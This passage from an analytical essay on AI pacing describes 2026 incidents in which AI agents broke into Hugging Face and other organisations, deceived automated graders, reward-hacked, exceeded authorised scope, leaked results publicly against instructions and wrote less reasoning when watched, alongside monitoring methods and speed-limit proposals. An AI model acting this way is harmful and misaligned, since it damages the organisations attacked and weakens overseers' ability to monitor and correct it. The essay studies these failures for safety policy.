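After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 45 days after it had linked its agents to the breach.

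The slowdown had a second cause, which is better evidence for gradual progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines levels of hacking ability. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High". On 7 August it said Astra might reach the next level, "Critical", and slowed the model's development as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached "Critical".

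A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. The warnings came in the right order, about seven months apart, and OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards with each release in between. OpenAI also classified Astra before releasing it and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

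The order is less clear if one includes models that OpenAI used only internally. In July, its agents found previously unknown flaws and broke into what the technical report calls hardened production environments while pursuing a general goal. This looks close to the second condition, although many agents worked together and a single agent might not have succeeded. The break-in happened almost four weeks before OpenAI said that any model might be Critical. For outsiders, the classification came before the dangerous model, but Hugging Face had already suffered roughly this kind of attack.

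OpenAI built a test for later models based on the breach. The models received the hardest tasks from the original hacking test and had an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra attempted none. In separate tests using prompts designed to get around safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they suggest that OpenAI had applied a lesson from July to a new model by September.

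A result of zero is more reassuring the more tests were run. If OpenAI ran 100, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At Anthropic, about one run in 23,500 led to an intrusion, and a few hundred tests would almost certainly miss a tendency that rare.

The lesson also arrived late in Astra's development. On 19 July, the day before OpenAI understood what had happened at Hugging Face, another model from the same family was already running in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI could still change Astra's later training, its safeguards and who had access to it, but much of the model had been built, as with GPT-2 in 2019. A developer therefore has two deadlines for learning a lesson, the start of the next model's training and that model's release, and it has fewer options for correction if it meets only the second.

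In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model was earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. It discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and continued from an earlier version of the model. Anthropic had been building tools to notice such behaviour since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which it had found a similar problem only late in training.

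By the spring, however, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to these tasks for about a month so that its checks could catch up, and found problems in over 10% of them. The pause solved a small version of the timing problem that whole models pose. The checks were still imperfect, since human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws of this kind contributed to the intrusions.

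It had also begun a company-wide security effort in early April and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. In that effort, it largely overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the intrusions were happening.

### Lessons that did not carry over

A developer can know about a fault before releasing its next model and still find the fault in that model. On 30 July Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had wrongly believed they were in a simulation. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in a different test, where testers had deliberately given it access. By the end of August Anthropic also blamed the models' own tendency to interpret evidence in ways that preserved their original beliefs,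 and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic had described both faults in reports on earlier models, so it had detected them in time but had not removed them. It had also still not fully diagnosed the intrusions more than four months after the first one. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest model involved, continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real. Encouragingly, the newest, an internal research model, stopped once it had reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from these three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

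On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI ended a pause and restarted its large training run, an agent in a training run again reached the internet without authorisation. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other tool-using work with its most capable models. OpenAI still could not reliably prevent such behaviour, but it disclosed the incident within five days.

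GPT-6.1 Astra is also mixed evidence. OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its scope in internal tests, so the improvement had apparently not carried over fully from the first Astra. But OpenAI found the problem before the planned release and shelved the model at some commercial cost, which is good evidence for the response condition.

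A safeguard can also work less well on a new model. Monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions was very useful after the Hugging Face breach, because the models had written openly about their attempts to deceive automated graders. OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. The lesson arrived in time for the next model, Astra, but OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

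Suppose a monitor misses 5% of an older model's harmful actions and 20% of a newer one's. The same number would get through if the newer model attempted a quarter as many. Better behaviour could therefore make up for worse monitoring, but a developer would need to measure both.

OpenAI says its system examines the model's internal activity and actions as well as its written reasoning, using roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Developers can accidentally make written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had mistakenly rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide what they are doing.

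### Iteration without public release

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, gives a favourable account of the company's strategy. OpenAI had given staff limited access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods, and the model had taken unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately.

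When OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and the ones they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

The post appeared on the day OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face breach. The two events are compatible, because OpenAI's monitoring had focused on staff use of its models and on leading training runs, and did not cover every test that involved tools. But they show that a lesson may fail to reach another team in the same company, even before there is a new model to apply it to.

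This deployment was internal, and so were the tests and training runs behind the other 2026 cases. These cases are much stronger evidence for iteration than for releasing each system to the public. The GPT-4o update is the only case in the table where the lesson came from public use.

The long-running model affected work outside OpenAI even though the company was using it only internally. OpenAI had told the model to use only an internal channel, but it published a result on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries in the same contest cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not reverse it.

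Internal tests can be riskier than public use. Testers often switch off the safeguards that customers get, to find out what the model itself can do. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their public safeguards would have prevented the behaviour seen in their incidents. They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, postponing public releases would not have prevented the breaches. Preventing them would have required pausing the tests or putting better protection around them.

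Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Astra's release had slipped by some weeks because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". In this case, an internal failure delayed a public release. But the interval between releases is generally a poor measure of how much time developers have to learn, because stronger models may already be running inside the company.

### Problems that nobody has noticed

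The table covers a handful of cases from two companies, and most of the dates come from the companies themselves. Some outside evidence supports these dates. Hugging Face published its own account before OpenAI did, and the Australian documents confirm when OpenAI's warning arrived. But outsiders can't check when someone inside a company first became suspicious, which is the date that matters most for the learning lag.

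Victims often don't notice an intrusion. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by its models, and neither had noticed. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not written to it. The reviews that uncovered these cases began because of the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had noticed without help. If it had missed the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI might have taken longer to look.

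The true average lag is therefore probably longer than the table suggests, because the table includes only problems that someone has found. Suppose ten intrusions happened six months ago, and developers found five of them after two months but still haven't found the other five. The average lag for the known cases would be two months, but the average for all ten would be at least four months and would keep rising until developers found the rest.

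By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records. The search goes back to November 2025. An intrusion from that month discovered in October 2026 would have gone undetected for about eleven months, far longer than any case in the table.

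## Proposals to make progress gradual by decision

AI progress could be gradual because the technology develops that way, or because people decide to make it gradual. Some argue for building powerful AI early, before much unused computing power accumulates. Others want developers to slow down at chosen points, and in 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined them.

### Building early

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave a short version of the case for building early. Many people at the company thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow, partly because starting early would leave less of a compute overhang.

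1. A model's capability depends heavily on the computation that goes into training it, so the available computing power limits the size of the next step.
2. Chip makers keep adding computing power whether or not AI developers use it.
3. Developers that already use everything available can grow only as fast as the supply does, which keeps their steps small.
4. If developers wait, the unused supply accumulates, and whoever starts again can take several steps at once.

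Suppose the supply of computation grows fourfold a year. A developer that uses all of it and trains a new model every six months can double the amount each time. After a two-year halt, its next model could use sixteen times as much as its last.

Supporters add that coordination is easier while only a few companies can build the most advanced models. They also think that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because researchers can then study powerful systems directly. If building early removes twelve months of preparation and adds four months to the takeoff, it helps only if a month during takeoff is more useful than three months before it.

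Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives some support for this last claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models. But some preparation doesn't require powerful models. Governments can train inspectors and negotiate agreements beforehand, and companies can secure their data centres. These jobs take months or years, and a takeoff might not leave enough time for them.

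The overhang argument also leaves out improvements in algorithms. A training method that is ten times as efficient has the same effect as having ten times as many chips, even if every existing chip is already in use. Using up spare computing power therefore removes only one source of large steps.

The second step of the argument is doubtful too, because AI developers help to create the supply. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, doubling about every five months. The essay attributes this growth to resources that existed before ChatGPT. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. This suggests that there was an overhang, but much of the capacity exists because AI became profitable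 and companies paid for it. If developers had waited, they would have found factories ready to convert, but probably not a thousandfold increase in available AI computing capacity.

An overhang also allows a large step without forcing developers to take one. A developer that resumed after a two-year halt could still choose to only double its computation at each step, if its competitors did the same. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a pause that ends with no limit on the size of later steps.

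### Slowing down at chosen points

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that more than 1,300 people signed it, from every leading AI company in the United States. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, puts the number at 1,134 in July, so others presumably signed later. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but did not demand an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support.

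Fist and Khan, of the US think tank the Institute for Progress, find three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They are uncertain about all three but favour preparations that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

In his 6 September essay "An Alien Mind", OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. The Tribune's *No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise* quotes his forecast that the next few years would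 probably bring further capability jumps "of equal or larger magnitude".

Amodei published his first essay a few days later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research.

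On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the pace of AI progress. One of these would be a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

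The speed limit would be a waiting period. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sceptical account of the essay, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

Such a wait limits the pace of progress in calendar time. If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, however fast the research becomes, and a 90-day wait allows four. Past incidents give some idea of which wait is long enough. OpenAI recognised the fault in GPT-4o within three days, but took eight weeks to identify the Medicare intrusion, and Anthropic's first intrusion went unnoticed for about three months. At the speed the companies were then searching, 14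 days would have been too short to find either intrusion, though a review that began immediately might have found them sooner.

A waiting period doesn't limit how much more capable each model is than the last. If developers respond by increasing capability more with each model, they gain time to study it, but any failures are more serious.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident prompted the delay. At the most recent rate of progress, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks. The delay creates little overhang, because a supply of computing power that grows fourfold a year increases by only about 17% in that time.

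### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limits on capability rather than waiting periods. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

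OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, for locating the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower scores are better. Its logarithm is the loss that appears in scaling laws. Pachocki had argued for this measure the week before in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which also disclosed the company's own scores. The scores were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

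If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a model with a score of s typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−s). The table lists these probabilities alongside OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
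| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative skills in computer security and mathematics |
| Model that OpenAI tried on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% | A rapid series of groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

The differences between models multiply from token to token, so they are larger than they look. A model at 0.76 assigns the correct next ten tokens about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

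OpenAI's curve rises unevenly over calendar time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. OpenAI attributes the steep acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and partly to automated research.

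The flat period may partly reflect how OpenAI measures perplexity. After GPT-4, the company changed how its models divide text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If each new token contained 10% more text, an equally good model would have about 10% more loss per token, which would take GPT-4's score from 0.91 to 1.00. This could have hidden real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but says OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

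Even a perfectly smooth curve would be weak evidence for the continuity premise. The curve records how well models predict code, and people matched abilities to scores afterwards. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. He thinks unfamiliar abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and that developers may not be testing for them.

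Equal distances on the curve may not represent equal progress either. No model can reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows where the floor is. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, the same distance as a move from 0.76 to 0.68. If the floor were 0.60, the first improvement would have removed about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and the second would remove half. OpenAI expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

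A limit based on perplexity alone would also not have covered some of the most important recent progress, including the move to reasoning models in 2024 and Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 from better software. Training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, since each trains and tests on different data. Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

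Perplexity is more useful for deciding when to pause and assess models. A developer can agree not to go below 0.70 until it has better ways to monitor its models, even if it doesn't know what will happen at that level. Such a limit also applies regardless of how the improvement was achieved. A limit on computation would not stop a developer that found a much more efficient training method, and Pachocki thinks AI could produce many such discoveries in quick succession as soon as 2027. He doubts that AI's contribution to alignment and monitoring would keep up.

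OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains why this is urgent. In safety tests, Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's November post would require more evidence than it had for Astra, but as Constantin points out, the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen after a violation.

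### Whether developers have abandoned the continuity premise

One could read these proposals as an admission that progress will not be gradual enough unless somebody slows it down. Amodei says that risk prevention needs time to catch up. Altman said it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Pachocki expects jumps and thinks a sudden transformation of AI research is plausible.

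The companies could reply that they never claimed progress would be slow. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, and an earlier OpenAI post that year foresaw a need to slow down at critical junctures. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reported that the company later raised the question of slowing development to study self-improving systems. Google DeepMind explicitly excluded calendar time from its assumption of gradual progress. Anthropic's first scaling policy included a promise to pause, though the company has since dropped the unconditional form of that promise.

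This reply is right about what the companies wrote. But they had planned to slow down at a later stage, and in 2026 both began saying that this stage had arrived or was close. OpenAI's March 2025 page had argued that steady progress would let developers learn as they went. In the November post, Altman and Brockman want developers to prove at each threshold that they have learned enough. They have kept the iterative strategy, but no longer rely on progress being gradual enough to give developers time to learn.

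Amodei wants to use the extra time to study current models, so his argument still depends on lessons carrying over from one model to the next. Pachocki is less confident that lessons will carry over, because he expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve. More time with today's models might therefore not be enough.

Business Today reports that Altman and Brockman also reject gradually handing control to AI. Even if a slow transition gave people time to correct every failure, it could still leave them with little control at the end. Their first principle therefore limits the outcome of the transition as well as its pace.

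### Rivals that do not slow down

Any company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Rodriguez argues that no company wants to slow down first, even if all agree that a slowdown would be safer, because a rival could use each week of delay to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework says that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

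A careful leader acting alone can gain only as much time as its lead allows. If it is three months ahead, two six-week delays use up the lead, and its rivals then set the pace. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The extra year or two he hopes for is longer than either lead, so on his figures the United States could not safely provide it alone unless something also slowed China.

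Amodei proposes to make up the difference partly by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing theft and unauthorised copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei says, because catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. If Mowshowitz is right, a slowdown by the leaders would also slow some of the companies that follow them.

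Neither government welcomed the first essay. President Donald Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Trump's objection has force against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but less against a delay of a few weeks or one that China also observes. But Amodei's chip restrictions make Chinese cooperation harder, since he is asking China to join an agreement while trying to keep it behind.

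Other critics accept that somebody should limit the pace but don't trust the industry to do it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might benefit from rules that slow its challengers. In comments quoted by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, says rules aimed at the largest developers would let them shape the regulations and exclude newcomers. He also says Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the power to stop AI. Because these objections concern who sets the limits, they apply much less to limits that an independent body sets and checks.

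Companies could slow their releases while their research continues. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's first essay, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse but not accidents during internal tests, like the one at Hugging Face. Unreleased capabilities would also accumulate, so the public would face a larger step whenever a company released them.

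A company's public support for pacing therefore doesn't prove that it has slowed down. Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's proposal in September. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although releases don't show how fast it was training their successors. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions, such as its pause in September, without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Evaluators inside each company could help to check this. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators, but says the companies have not given them the full employee-like access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.
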